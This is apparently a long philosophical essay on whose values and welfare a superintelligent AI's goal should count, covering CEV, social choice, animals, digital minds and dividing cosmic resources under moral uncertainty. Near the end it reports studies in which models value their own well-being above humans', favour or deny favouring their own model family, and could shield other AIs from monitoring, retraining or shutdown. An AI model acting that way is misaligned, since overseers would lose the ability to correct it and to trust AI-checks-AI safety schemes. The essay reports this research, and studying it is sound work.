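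If there are no moral facts, nothing makes everyone converge on the same answer. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. As a hypothetical example, if two people have to settle ten such questions and have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each, they have about a 35 per cent chance of agreeing on all ten. If they have only a 50 per cent chance of agreeing on each, their chance of agreeing on all ten falls to about one in a thousand.

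The second half of the dilemma seems stronger than the first. CEV could avoid the motivation problem because it idealises what people care about as well as what they believe, but this makes people alive now more likely to reject the result. CEV does not address the open questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt the common view that humans would agree with one another while aliens and AIs would not. They expect either hardly any convergence or convergence among many kinds of minds, because shared human nature is too vague to settle such precise questions.

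This only partly undermines CEV. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want only "emergency first aid" from it, such as protection from extinction, and most people could agree on that without sharing a theory of welfare. Filling the accessible region with one kind of experience would require the detailed agreement that MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect. CEV may therefore be a fairly good way to keep humanity safe, but a poor one for deciding what to do with billions of galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade between people with different moral views.

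### What designers have to settle first

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) argues that designers who want an AI to follow society's values must first decide whose views count (*standing*), how the AI finds out what those views are (*measurement*), and how it combines them (*aggregation*). These choices match three parts of the original formula. Designers can't "let the AI figure it out", because any process for making these choices already depends on them. For example, when men voted to let women vote, an earlier decision had already limited standing to men.

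Deciding whose values the AI should count is difficult even among humans. Including violent psychopaths could corrupt the result, but ideas about who is mad or bad have changed a great deal over the centuries. Excluding children under 15 would leave out about a quarter of all humans. Future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive, and if only present people count, the AI may let them use up resources at their descendants' expense. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* points out that CEV counts only humans who exist now, so animals matter only if those humans would care about them.

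The choice of aggregation rule can also reverse a decision. Suppose 100 people have to decide what happens to a distant galaxy. After idealisation, 60 prefer hedonium with a strength of 1 each, and 40 prefer settlement by humans with a strength of 2 each. A majority vote gives hedonium. Adding up the strengths gives settlement, by 80 to 60. A rule that requires 75 per cent agreement leaves the galaxy empty. If 100 future beings also have standing and each prefers hedonium with a strength of 1, adding up the strengths gives hedonium, by 160 to 80. The AI could ask people which rule they prefer, but it would need a rule to combine their answers.

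Yudkowsky agrees that a procedure has to start with some group, and would let the humans who exist today decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next round. Allowing such revisions is an advantage over a fixed formula, since the first version only has to be good enough to find a better one. But leaving out a group whose interests matter is harder to correct than misreading what living people want. Living people may object if the AI misreads them, but an excluded group has no say in the next round, and those who do have a say may benefit from keeping it out.

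Baum also questions the reasons for consulting society. If the reason is fairness, designers still have to decide who is entitled to a say. If the reason is that crowds are wise, someone needs a standard for judging which results are better, and using the crowd's own views as that standard would be circular. Designers who consult society to avoid doing ethics still have to do it, because every way of setting up the process is an ethical choice.

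A procedure that follows society's values also gives people a reason to change those values first. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum 2024) describes this as a neglected danger for CEV and similar schemes. A summary of the work by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Baum works, mentions extreme versions in which someone uses fertility policy or even genocide to change who makes up society. Idealisation might undo the effects of propaganda, but it can't draw on the views of people who are dead or were never born.

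Indirect specification could still leave much of the work to the AI. An AI following CEV could investigate what well-being is, how to compare populations and whether to gamble on tiny probabilities, so the designers wouldn't need to know the answers. They would need to decide whose views to start with and how to idealise and combine them, and then get the AI to follow the procedure faithfully. That last task is the value-loading problem again, and it may be no easier for a procedure than for a formula.

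They would also have to accept that the answer might not be to maximise well-being. Supporters of the original proposal could avoid this by fixing that goal and asking the AI only what people, on reflection, would mean by "well-being". But then the procedure could no longer reject the goal itself, and the AI might replace people who wanted to survive, even though it was using their definition of well-being.

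## Whose welfare should count

Suppose a farmer puts an AI in charge of a dairy. The AI takes orders from the farmer and pursues a goal that its developers wrote after consulting the public. That goal includes the cows' welfare, so the cows affect what the AI does, although they give it no orders and nobody consulted them about the goal.

Whose instructions an AI follows, whose views shape its goal, and whose welfare the goal includes are three separate questions. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), for example, the views of everyone alive today shape the goal, and those people decide whose welfare it includes. A well-being maximiser might count everyone's welfare without following anyone's instructions. "Standing" can mean either having one's views shape the goal or having one's welfare included in it, and the two meanings are easily confused.

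### Instructions, preferences, interests and values

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI could follow. In an invented example, a woman with a gambling habit tells her AI to get her as much money as it can by Friday.

| What the AI follows | What it might do | Why this may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Her literal instructions | Sell her house for cash | She never meant that |
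| Her intentions | Put her savings into risky shares, as she had in mind | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Her revealed preferences | Place bets, because that is what she usually does with money | People often choose what is bad for them, and people who have had little learn to want little |
| Her informed preferences | Help her ruin her brother's business, which she would want even if she were rational and knew all the facts | Reason and information don't rule out cruelty |
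| Her interests | Pay off her debts, with her brother's money if necessary | What is good for her may still be wrong |
| Values | Pay off her debts with her own money | People disagree about values |

The original proposal belongs in the fifth row, extended from one woman to everyone with standing. Gabriel thinks an AI guided by interests would avoid many harms, but that its designers would still need principles for trading one person's interests against another's. They would also have to decide whether the interests of unborn people, animals and other sentient beings count. Values can cover all these interests, as well as things that may matter without being good for anyone, such as the natural environment. But an AI can only follow somebody's beliefs about values, so designers must again ask whose views shape the goal.

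Gabriel argues that designers should not build the moral theory they think is true into a powerful technology, because reasonable people will go on disagreeing about morality and this would impose one theory on everyone else. He considers three fairer methods. Designers could use principles that many cultures already accept, such as human rights. They could use the principles people would choose behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own wealth, position or moral beliefs. Or they could combine people's actual views, for example by voting.

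All three are ways of being fair to people. Someone behind the veil of ignorance still knows that they are a person, so they have no selfish reason to protect pigs. A designer could change the thought experiment so that nobody knows their species, but the designer would then be deciding, before the procedure begins, that animals have standing.

Training methods may also favour utilitarian answers. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise total reward, much as utilitarians try to maximise total well-being. Gabriel suspects that this makes it easier to give an AI a utilitarian goal than one that respects rights, which forbid treating an individual in certain ways even when doing so would increase total well-being.

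### The operator, the living and the unborn

The narrowest option is to count only the welfare of the operator, the person or company that runs the AI. This makes responsibility clear and leaves the protection of strangers to laws and courts. It also avoids relying on the AI to weigh strangers' welfare for itself, which may lead it to act against its operator by mistake. This is reasonable for an AI that does somebody's accounts, but not for a superintelligence, because no court could restrain its operator.

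Moret illustrates this with "CEO-CEV", which extrapolates only the wishes of the head of the company that builds the first superintelligence. After enough reflection, this person might care about everyone equally. But hardly anyone else would accept the risk that they might not, if they could have a version of CEV that included them from the start.

A goal could instead count everyone alive today but nobody born later. Living people bear the risks of building a superintelligence, can agree or object to building it, and exist whatever the AI does. Which future people exist depends on what the AI does, and according to some views in population ethics, nobody has a complaint about never being born. But a decision made today can harm someone who will be born in any case just as badly as someone who is already alive.

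Living people care about their descendants, so a goal based only on present interests would give future people some protection. Gabriel notes that this concern weakens for people in the distant future, and concludes that it is better to count them for their own sake. That seems right for a plan that lasts billions of years, because almost everyone it affects has yet to be born. Counting their welfare doesn't require giving them a say in the goal. Nobody can ask them for their views, and an AI that gave them votes would have a reason to create people who agreed with it.

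### Stopping at humans

In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams defended giving humans special weight. He argued that things can be important only to someone, not to the universe, so nobody can show from a cosmic point of view that humans matter more than other creatures or that they matter equally. He thought that humans matter more *to us*, and that the fact that somebody is human is a reason we act on all the time.

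Williams also distrusted the idea of a perfectly impartial observer who takes in all the suffering in the world. He thought that if we really felt all of it and acted on what we felt, we would destroy the planet if we could. The AI in the proposal is close to being such an observer. In another of his examples, wise and fair-minded aliens conclude that the world would be better without us. Williams thought it would be proper to ask any humans who agreed with the aliens which side they were on.

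The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer compares favouring our own species to racism and sexism. Bernard Williams replied that racists nearly always feel they need a further claim, such as that the other group is stupid, and that these claims are false. He thought "She's a human being" needs no such support as a reason to favour someone. However, this describes how people defend their prejudices, and a prejudice that nobody feels any need to defend could still be unjustified. Asking which side someone is on doesn't justify favouring humans either, since people also ask that in unjust wars.

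Partiality has limits even where it is reasonable. Parents may feed their own children first, but they may not torture other people's children to amuse their own. Loyalty to one's own species also gives only humans a reason to favour humans. An AI is not human, so its builders would have to make it favour us.

Giving human welfare extra weight would also do little to protect humans from a maximiser. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated minds at a time. About 10¹⁰ humans are alive now, so if each simulated mind were as well off as each human, a human's welfare would have to count 10²⁸ times as much for the two groups to count equally.

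Giving humans absolute priority would prevent other beings from ever outweighing them through numbers alone. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for testing the moral behaviour of AI agents, includes a ranking that puts avoiding any harm to humans first, then avoiding harm to animals, then avoiding harm to robots. It justifies this order partly by appealing to a permission, or duty, to prefer particular individuals. The ranking is only a test case. As a plan for the universe, it would make a single bruise on a human matter more than the agony of a trillion pigs.

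### Putting animals into CEV

The obvious reason to count animals is that they can feel pain too. People who accept this still disagree about whether an AI's goal has to mention animals. Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have both suggested that it may not have to. On this view, if animals ought to count, humans who had reflected properly would want them to, and an AI that followed those humans' wishes would take care of animals. Russell also doubts that humans should build a machine that gives animals more weight than humans give them.

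Moret replies with a second invented proposal, "men-CEV", which extrapolates only men's wishes. Men might, on reflection, want women's interests to count equally, so the same defence could be made for leaving women out, but few people would find it good enough. The risk that an excluded group's interests will be neglected is greater for animals, since people care most about those who resemble them, and humans already kill and torment enormous numbers of animals for a small gain in taste.

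Moret's alternative, Sentientist CEV, aims to fulfil the wishes that all sentient beings would agree on if they thought for much longer in more ideal conditions. The AI would model a squirrel's mind, for example, and work out what the squirrel would want if it knew more and could reason. Moret admits that we have no idea what that would be. But humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, and the idealisation is supposed to give both humans and squirrels the abilities they lack.

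The main argument for including animals and digital minds is that excluding them could lead to suffering on an astronomical scale. Humans who cared too little about other minds might spread wildlife to new planets because they find nature beautiful, even though many wild animals may experience more suffering than enjoyment. They might also run detailed simulations of history for research or entertainment. Digital minds would be at particular risk because they are easy to copy, they may be unable to resist, and it may be hard to tell that they are suffering. Moret thinks that even a small chance of such suffering outweighs many other considerations.

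Future beings make the proposal harder to design. If the AI had to satisfy everyone who would exist after its action, it could create huge numbers of minds with very simple wishes and satisfy those wishes. Moret avoids this by having the AI consult only beings that already exist and add new ones as they appear. If someone began simulating miserable minds, those minds would join the group at once, and their overwhelming wish to stop suffering would count.

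This solution has two weaknesses. The victims get a say only after they have started to suffer, and the first group could still create new beings who would vote as it wished. Moret expects the idealised members not to do this, but he considers that sort of trust in idealised wishes unsafe in ordinary CEV.

Yudkowsky has objected that animals' extrapolated wishes might be alien to us, and that predators might want violence. Moret answers that the prey's wishes would count too, and that few desires are as strong as the desire to escape agony. Another objection is that most voters would reject the scheme. Moret replies that democracy requires giving a say to everyone a decision affects, and that a vote limited to humans can't settle who should be allowed to vote.

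The comparison with men-CEV seems strong when the question is whose welfare should count, since women and animals can both suffer from being left out. It is weaker when the question is whose views should count, because a woman left out of men-CEV has opinions about how the world should be run, whereas a squirrel's opinions would come almost entirely from the idealisation. Designers could give animals most of the protection of being included in CEV by putting their welfare into the goal directly, but they would then need a theory of welfare, which CEV was meant to make unnecessary.

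Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to build Sentientist CEV. A small error in specifying the goal, such as one that reversed it, would do more damage if the goal covered digital minds than if it ignored them. And if powerful people strongly preferred a humans-only version, pushing for the wider version could provoke a backlash that left other beings worse off.

### What would give a digital mind standing

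The argument for counting animals but not digital minds is that we have good evidence that animals feel and very little that computers could. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that consciousness depends on biological mechanisms, and that the greater danger is that we will wrongly give machines moral standing because they seem conscious. If he is right, a maximiser that counted digital minds could use the resources of whole galaxies to run machines that feel nothing.

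Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes two principles on the other side. Both concern two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience:

1. Substrate non-discrimination: if the beings differ only in what they are made of, they have the same moral status.
2. Ontogeny non-discrimination: if they differ only in how they came into existence, they have the same moral status.

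The first rules out ignoring a mind merely because it runs on silicon, and the second rules out ignoring it merely because a company designed it. Seth could accept both, because they apply only if the digital mind has the same experience. They show that material and origin don't matter in themselves, but leave open which machines are conscious.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some AI systems may already have welfare, whether or not they are conscious. They focus on language agents, programs that combine a language model with files recording the agent's observations, goals and plans. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, so it invited the residents and asked what they would like to do there.

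On most theories of belief and desire, a state counts as a belief or desire because of how it guides behaviour. The agent therefore wanted the party, and if well-being consists of satisfied desires, its life went better when the party took place. Objective list theories give a similar result, since agents can apparently have knowledge and achievements. Hedonism gives less support to the view that these agents have well-being. They probably have no pleasure if pleasure is a distinctive feeling, but if it is an attitude, they might have some, or a small change to their design might give them some.

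Many people would object that nothing can be good or bad for a thing that feels nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone's life can improve during a dreamless sleep if their desires are fulfilled. They also imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no conscious experiences. If friendships and achievements don't benefit this being, it is hard to see why they would if it also had a single unchanging experience of a plain white field.

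This is a good argument against treating consciousness as an entry requirement for welfare. Someone who thinks consciousness is essential can reply that the being must be conscious *of* its friendships and achievements, or at least enjoy them. That reply excludes the white-field case, but it also means rejecting simple versions of the desire theory, on which people benefit when their desires are satisfied even if they never find out.

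The argument might also imply that too many things have welfare. Fictional characters might count, since a novelist can work out in detail what each one believes and wants, and so might companies such as Microsoft, which seem to have goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a thing has no beliefs or desires of its own if everything it does is explained by someone else's thoughts about what it should do. For example, a puppet moves because the puppeteer decides how it should move, and Microsoft sues because a lawyer decides that it should.

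Even with that restriction, the view would make it very easy for a maximiser to mass-produce minds whose desires are simple to satisfy, since a desire could be a line in a text file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't recommend this. They conclude that we may never resolve the uncertainty, and that in the meantime it would be wrong to make an AI worse off without a compensating benefit.

### Persons without feelings

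*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) starts from Rawls's account of who counts as a full member of a political community and does not appeal to welfare at all. A full member has two "moral powers": the capacity for a sense of justice, which means understanding fair terms of cooperation and acting from them, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life.

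Neither power seems to require feelings. Rawls wanted citizens to act *from* principles of justice, not merely follow them while it benefits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think this is a matter of reliability. A citizen with the first power would keep to the principles even if breaking them became to their advantage. Researchers could test an AI for this more thoroughly than anyone can test a human, by running it through many situations that place it in a powerful majority or a weak minority.

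They don't think that any current AI has the two powers, or that the powers will appear by accident, but developers might soon be able to build them in. They describe four possible responses:

- Revise Rawls's account by requiring sentience.
- Reject the account.
- Extend human rights to artificial persons as they stand.
- Rethink what different kinds of person owe one another.

They prefer the fourth. Requiring sentience would make a person's standing depend on a property that nobody can demonstrate, and societies have a long record of denying that others have the qualities required to be a person. Extending human rights unchanged wouldn't work either. Under a rule of one vote per person, an artificial person could get as many votes as it liked by splitting into copies, then merge them again later.

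Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject the objection that what matters is whether an AI can suffer. They argue that we owe people much more than good feelings, and that an AI with our powers of reasoning would deserve more than that too. Their account fits the original proposal awkwardly, because an artificial person that felt nothing would have no welfare on a hedonistic theory, and the maximiser would have nothing to add up. It would still have claims to be consulted and treated justly, but those concern whose views count. The account also needs supplementing to cover animals, which lack the two powers. Rawls thought that we owe them compassion but not justice.

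### More than human status

If moral status comes in degrees, some beings might have more of it than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom call such a being a super-patient, as distinct from a super-beneficiary, which gets more welfare than a human from the same resources. Suppose an AI can spare either a human or a digital mind an hour of pain that would be equally bad for both, at −10 each. If the human has a status of 1 and the digital mind a status of 5, the AI would count the pains as −10 and −50 and spare the digital mind.

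The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks there could be beings with higher moral status than humans. In his view, status depends on psychological capacities, and a machine could have more of these than any human. Others hold that humans have full moral status, which nothing can exceed. There is a reason for this limit besides human self-interest. If more capacity always means more status, some humans have less status than others, which most people reject. Giving equal status to everyone above some threshold of capacity avoids this, but it is hard to define a threshold that includes infants and people with severe mental disabilities.

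Digital minds could also have unusually strong claims without having any special moral status. Shulman and Bostrom think companies might delete a mind as soon as a better version could use its hardware. Huge numbers of mature minds could then exist for only a few days despite being able to live for centuries. If dying young is a great misfortune, these minds would have a strong claim to more time.

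### Deferring to a cosmic host

Beings from alien civilisations are the last candidates. If welfare matters wherever it occurs, their happiness counts as much as ours, and a maximiser should not clear an inhabited planet to make room for its own projects. Someone who shares Williams's loyalty would still put humans first. In practice, the AI could ignore most aliens because it will never be able to affect them.

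Their *views* could matter in a stranger way. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft written as a list of notes, argues that we should build a superintelligence that respects the norms of whoever is most powerful in the whole of existence:

1. A "cosmic host" probably exists. It might consist of advanced civilisations elsewhere in a vast or infinite universe, the people running our world if it is a simulation, one or more gods, or superintelligences that we build later.
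2. The host may care about what happens in regions it doesn't control.
3. Its members may share norms, either because advanced minds come to similar values or because they predict one another's choices and cooperate.
4. We would have reasons to respect these norms. The host might reward or penalise us. We may also owe it some deference, as a guest follows the rules of a house. And it probably knows more about morality than we do, as it does about everything else.
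5. A superintelligence could work out what the norms are far better than we can, so we should make it a "good cosmic citizen" that is modest, law-abiding and cooperative.

A citizen of this kind could use part of its resources as it liked, but it could not decide how large that part was. The norms might allot one vote to each person, to each civilisation or even to each joule of energy. Bostrom suggests that a "hard maximizing mindset" might be wrong. If so, an AI that claimed every reachable galaxy for happiness would not be a good citizen, even if it created a great deal of happiness.

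The comparison with a guest is misleading because a guest can ask what the rules are, and we have never heard from the host. Bostrom concedes that our own moral thinking may be our only evidence about the host's moral opinions. If so, appealing to the host gives us no guidance beyond what we already had. Power is also weak evidence of authority, since a powerful host might be cruel. Bostrom's example of a law-abiding immigrant concerns laws that are only mildly harmful, and obeying an order to commit an atrocity would need a much stronger justification than politeness towards a host.

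With so little evidence, the idea can also support almost any policy. Bostrom tentatively infers that the host would dislike delays that made it much more likely that we never build superintelligence, but it is easy to imagine a host that would rather we didn't build it. A more modest recommendation holds whether or not there is a host. An AI should keep its options open and avoid irreversible claims on the universe until it knows who else is there.

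### What developers tell their models

Developers' published rules deal mostly with instructions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, names three kinds of "principal" whose instructions count: Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. The constitution treats welfare separately. Claude is supposed to care about the people its actions affect, even those it doesn't work for, and to weigh the interests of non-human beings that matter morally. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Claude is such a being.

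OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. Its stated aims include preventing serious harm to users or others, and the company's mission is to benefit all of humanity. Microsoft's draft code of conduct goes further on control, ranking human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, and requiring models to accept being shut down, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). These rules settle who is in charge, but a model could follow them while giving animals' welfare a lot of weight or none.

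Tse and colleagues argue that the main alignment methods take no account of animals, and so leave out most of the beings whose interests matter (reported in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, 2026). Anthropic's constitution is at least a partial exception. *Positive Alignment* (2026) says developers should explicitly weigh human prosperity against the flourishing of animals, and take precautions in case AI systems can feel.

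Some precautions for AI systems already exist. Anthropic started a research programme on model welfare in 2025. The company included a welfare assessment in the documentation for Claude Opus 4 and lets some models end persistently abusive conversations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this ability as a safeguard with little downside in case the models' welfare matters. The public seems ambivalent. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports that people routinely leave AIs out of the group they think deserves moral concern, yet express some concern for AIs' welfare.

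### How models weigh humans, animals and AIs

Written principles may differ from what a model has learned. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a way to measure the weights a model gives to different groups. Researchers ask it to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving various numbers of lives in different countries, and fit a curve for each kind of life:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives and a and b are constants for that group. Suppose the curve for group X is ln(N) and the curve for group Y is ln(N) + 2. One life in Y is then worth as much as e², or about 7.4, lives in X.

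Measured this way, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. It also valued its own well-being above that of the average middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some humans. No developer would have chosen these weights. However, they come from forced choices between short descriptions and may not reflect settled views, because a model has to pick an option even when it has no settled view.

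Small changes in a description can reverse such choices. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) tested Apple's AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on 31 absurd versions of the trolley problem. All four assistants diverted a runaway trolley from five lobsters towards one cat, but they let it kill the lobsters when the cat was given the name Henry.

Models' attitudes to animals also depend on how researchers ask. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) found that most models showed slightly less prejudice against animals than people did on a questionnaire. Yet when the models had to choose between saving one human and saving several animals, they chose the human more often than people did. They usually judged statements that discriminated against animals morally acceptable. When asked to continue texts that justified harming animals, they often complied if the animals were pigs, cows or chickens but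 almost always refused if they were cats, dogs or dolphins. That pattern probably reflects cultural attitudes in their training data, since pigs don't obviously feel less than dogs.

Other experiments put the model in the position of an AI that has to act. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 older models three dilemmas about androids, with 118 samples for each model.

| Dilemma | How often models put human interests first | Models that did so more than half the time |
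|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice an android to save a human | 94 to 100% | 12 of 12 |
| Sacrifice an android for information that can save a human | 61 to 100% | 12 of 12 |
| Kill an android to obtain information vital to human safety | 0 to 100% | 5 of 12 |

This may be consistent, although Li and colleagues think otherwise. Many people would divert a trolley to save a life but refuse to shoot someone for information, without thinking that the victim's life is worth more in the second case. The models may have learned a rule against killing as a means to an end. If so, their answers to the third dilemma are weak evidence of how much they value an android's welfare. The huge differences between models are harder to explain. GPT-4.1 mini always killed the android and GPT-4o mini never did, although both came from the same company.

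The most realistic tests so far involve AIs that work together. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) placed five models in seven working environments and recorded whether they acted as if another AI's welfare mattered. In one, a model managed another AI whose code was getting insulting reviews. In another, a second AI could finish its work only if the model gave up places in a queue for computing time. In a third, the model was asked to design an experiment that might distress its AI subjects.

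Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most concern overall and GPT-5.5 the least, but the ranking varied between settings. Grok 4.3 almost never comforted another AI, yet it was the most willing to give up its place in the queue. In experiments that set AI subjects impossible tasks, Claude gave the subjects a way to leave, without being asked, in 29 per cent of cases, GPT in 18 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2 per cent. Taken together, Claude, GPT and Gemini comforted an AI they managed in 43 per cent of cases, but supported a struggling peer in only 14 per cent.

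Claude and Gemini also treated members of their own model family better than others, while Grok treated other Groks worse. Averaged over all settings, the difference was as large as 13 percentage points. When Claude dealt with another Claude, it admitted favouring the other model in 10 per cent of cases, denied doing so in 3 per cent and usually didn't mention favouritism.

Cassel and colleagues call all this *apparent* concern, since a model may comfort another AI because it has read a lot of polite correspondence, or help it in order to finish a joint project. They also point out that real concern could be dangerous. Monitoring, retraining or shutting down an AI might harm it if it has welfare, so a model that cared about other AIs could have a motive to shield them from human control. Many safety plans use one AI to check another, and these plans fail if the two protect each other.

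## Dividing resources between humans and more efficient minds

An AI that counts every being's welfare equally could still give almost everything to super-beneficiaries, minds that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Several philosophers have looked for a way to give such minds most of the universe without destroying humanity.

### The Milky Way reserve and the three policies

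Bostrom's 2014 compromise, which Häggström quotes, was to turn everything into hedonium except "a small preserve, say the Milky Way". Bostrom thought this would leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. Current estimates are lower, at about 20 billion (Ord) and about 4 billion (Armstrong and Sandberg), but the preserve would still take only a tiny share of the total.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

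- A: humans get everything.
- B: super-beneficiaries get everything.
- C: super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, policy C gives humans two million of them. A total utilitarian would consider C almost as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom think that an ordinary human might find C at least 90 per cent as desirable as A, because even 0.01 per cent of those galaxies is vastly more than people have now.

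An invented scale shows where such a figure could come from. Suppose people gain one point for every tenfold increase in the energy they have. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts today and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶, so having all the Sun's output would be worth about 13 points. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) puts the number of accessible star systems at roughly 10²². If they were all like ours, having all of them would be worth about 35 points. Policy C gives humans a ten-thousandth of that energy, which lowers their score by four points to 31, or 89 per cent of what they would get from having everything. The table also assumes that super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans.

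| Division | Humans' share | Value to a total utilitarian | Value on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything | 0.1% | 100% |
| B | Nothing | 100% | Below zero, because everyone dies |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | 89% |
| Milky Way reserve | One galaxy in 20 billion | More than 99.99999% | 71% |

Both sides would prefer C to a coin toss between A and B, which would give each side, on average, at most about half of what it wants. Shulman and Bostrom therefore recommend making C more likely before anyone knows which side will prevail. They would also include safeguards against the mass production of misery, which people of almost every moral view want to prevent.

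The human scale matters a great deal here. Someone who wants as many human descendants as possible would value C at only 0.01 per cent of A.

### Häggström's objection

Häggström objects that the size of the fraction is irrelevant, because the other galaxies are the same either way. If the Milky Way could hold either 10²⁴ thriving beings or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, choosing the reserve means that for every being who lives there, 10²¹ happier beings never exist. Excusing this because the other galaxies are full of pleasure seems like excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive.

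Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve but admits that the argument from fractions might be tempting in the moment. In a later paper, he calls the reserve "an astonishing compromise".

This objection succeeds if the total view is correct, because losing 10⁴⁵ happy lives is then equally bad however many other happy lives there are. The fraction lost would matter if value had an upper limit, but total utilitarians don't believe it has one. The reserve therefore needs a different defence.

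### The claims of people who already exist

One possible defence is that people alive today have claims that merely possible beings lack. On a strict person-affecting view, we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and we have a duty not to create them if they would harm existing people. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues similarly that humans have reason to oppose creating beings whose claims would outrank their own.

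Shulman and Bostrom reply that the strict view also implies we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Most people would accept only a weaker version, which gives existing people some extra weight. But because digital minds could vastly outnumber humans, extra weight would do little to restrain a maximiser, and people would also need a right to their share of resources.

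Such a right would require relatively few resources, since giving each of the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive today a star system would use one part in a trillion of the accessible systems. However, the right would justify a reserve only for these people, not for their unborn descendants. Once super-beneficiaries exist, they too have the claims of existing beings.

Some person-affecting views are asymmetric, holding that we have no duty to create happy beings but a strong duty not to create miserable ones. On these views, humans should accept large sacrifices if necessary to prevent the creation of digital minds in agony. Some versions also require the future to contain enough happiness to outweigh its suffering, which could be a reason to create many super-beneficiaries after all.

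### Two ways to act under moral uncertainty

People who aren't sure that the total view is right have another reason to set something aside for humans. How much they should set aside depends on how they handle their uncertainty.

Suppose an AI's designers have 60 per cent credence in the total view and 40 per cent in a view on which only human welfare counts. Let *x* be the share of resources that humans get. For simplicity, assume that the value of a division is 1 − *x* on the total view and √*x* on the human-centred view. The square root reflects that each extra galaxy is worth less to people than the one before.

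The most widely defended method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, explain by analogy with ordinary expected value. Each moral theory gives every option a score. The designers multiply each score by their credence in the theory, add up the results and pick the option with the highest total. Here they maximise

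0.6 × (1 − *x*) + 0.4 × √*x*

which gives humans one ninth of the resources, or about 11 per cent.

The alternative is a moral parliament, which Bostrom (2009) proposed as a metaphor. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the designers' credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the negotiation precise with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. It takes what each theory would gain from a deal, raises that gain to the power of the credence, and multiplies the results. If neither side gets anything without a deal, the delegates maximise

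(1 − *x*)^0.6 × (√*x*)^0.4

which gives humans 25 per cent.

The gap between the methods widens if the human-centred view wants as many resources as possible, or if the total view regards the decision as far more important:

| How the views value the resources | Humans' share, maximising expected choiceworthiness | Humans' share, bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 11% | 25% |
| The human-centred view values *x* instead of √*x* | 0% | 40% |
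| As above, but the total view's scores are 1,000 times as large | 0.00001% | 25% |

If both views value each galaxy as much as the last, maximising expected choiceworthiness gives everything to one side. Bargaining instead chooses the division with the largest product of the two views' scores. Both sides get something, because the product is zero if either gets nothing. Multiplying all of one view's scores by 1,000 doesn't change the best division, because it multiplies every possible product by the same number.

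The bargaining method therefore answers Häggström's objection, which the other method may not do. If 10⁴⁵ lives enter the calculation at full value, they overwhelm the human-centred view even when the designers have only 1 per cent credence in the total view, which is another form of fanaticism. A designer could avoid this by putting the theories on a common scale, perhaps by rescaling every theory's scores to run from 0 to 1, but there is no agreed way to choose the scale.

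The parliament has weaknesses too. The result depends on what would happen without a deal. If super-beneficiaries would then get everything, delegates for the total view have nothing to gain by negotiating, and humans get nothing. Voting can also fail to produce a clear winner. With three equally credible theories, two thirds of the delegates might prefer X to Y, two thirds Y to Z, and two thirds Z to X. If the parliament decides issues one at a time, it can make a series of choices that is worse than some other series according to every theory. Deciding everything at once avoids this but may be impossibly complicated.

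Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in a draft of their paper that bargaining was worse than at least one form of maximising expected choiceworthiness, but they left the question open in the version published in 2024.

Newberry and Ord prefer a different procedure for the parliament. In a simple vote on Shulman and Bostrom's policies, B would beat A by 60 votes to 40. Newberry and Ord would instead have the delegates negotiate in the belief that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Each side would then believe it faced a serious risk of getting its worst outcome, so both should agree on C. An ordinary vote actually decides, and C wins.

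All of these methods require the AI itself to have some doubt about which moral view is right. An AI that was certain of the total view would have nothing to hedge against, even if its designers had been uncertain.

### When moral views can trade

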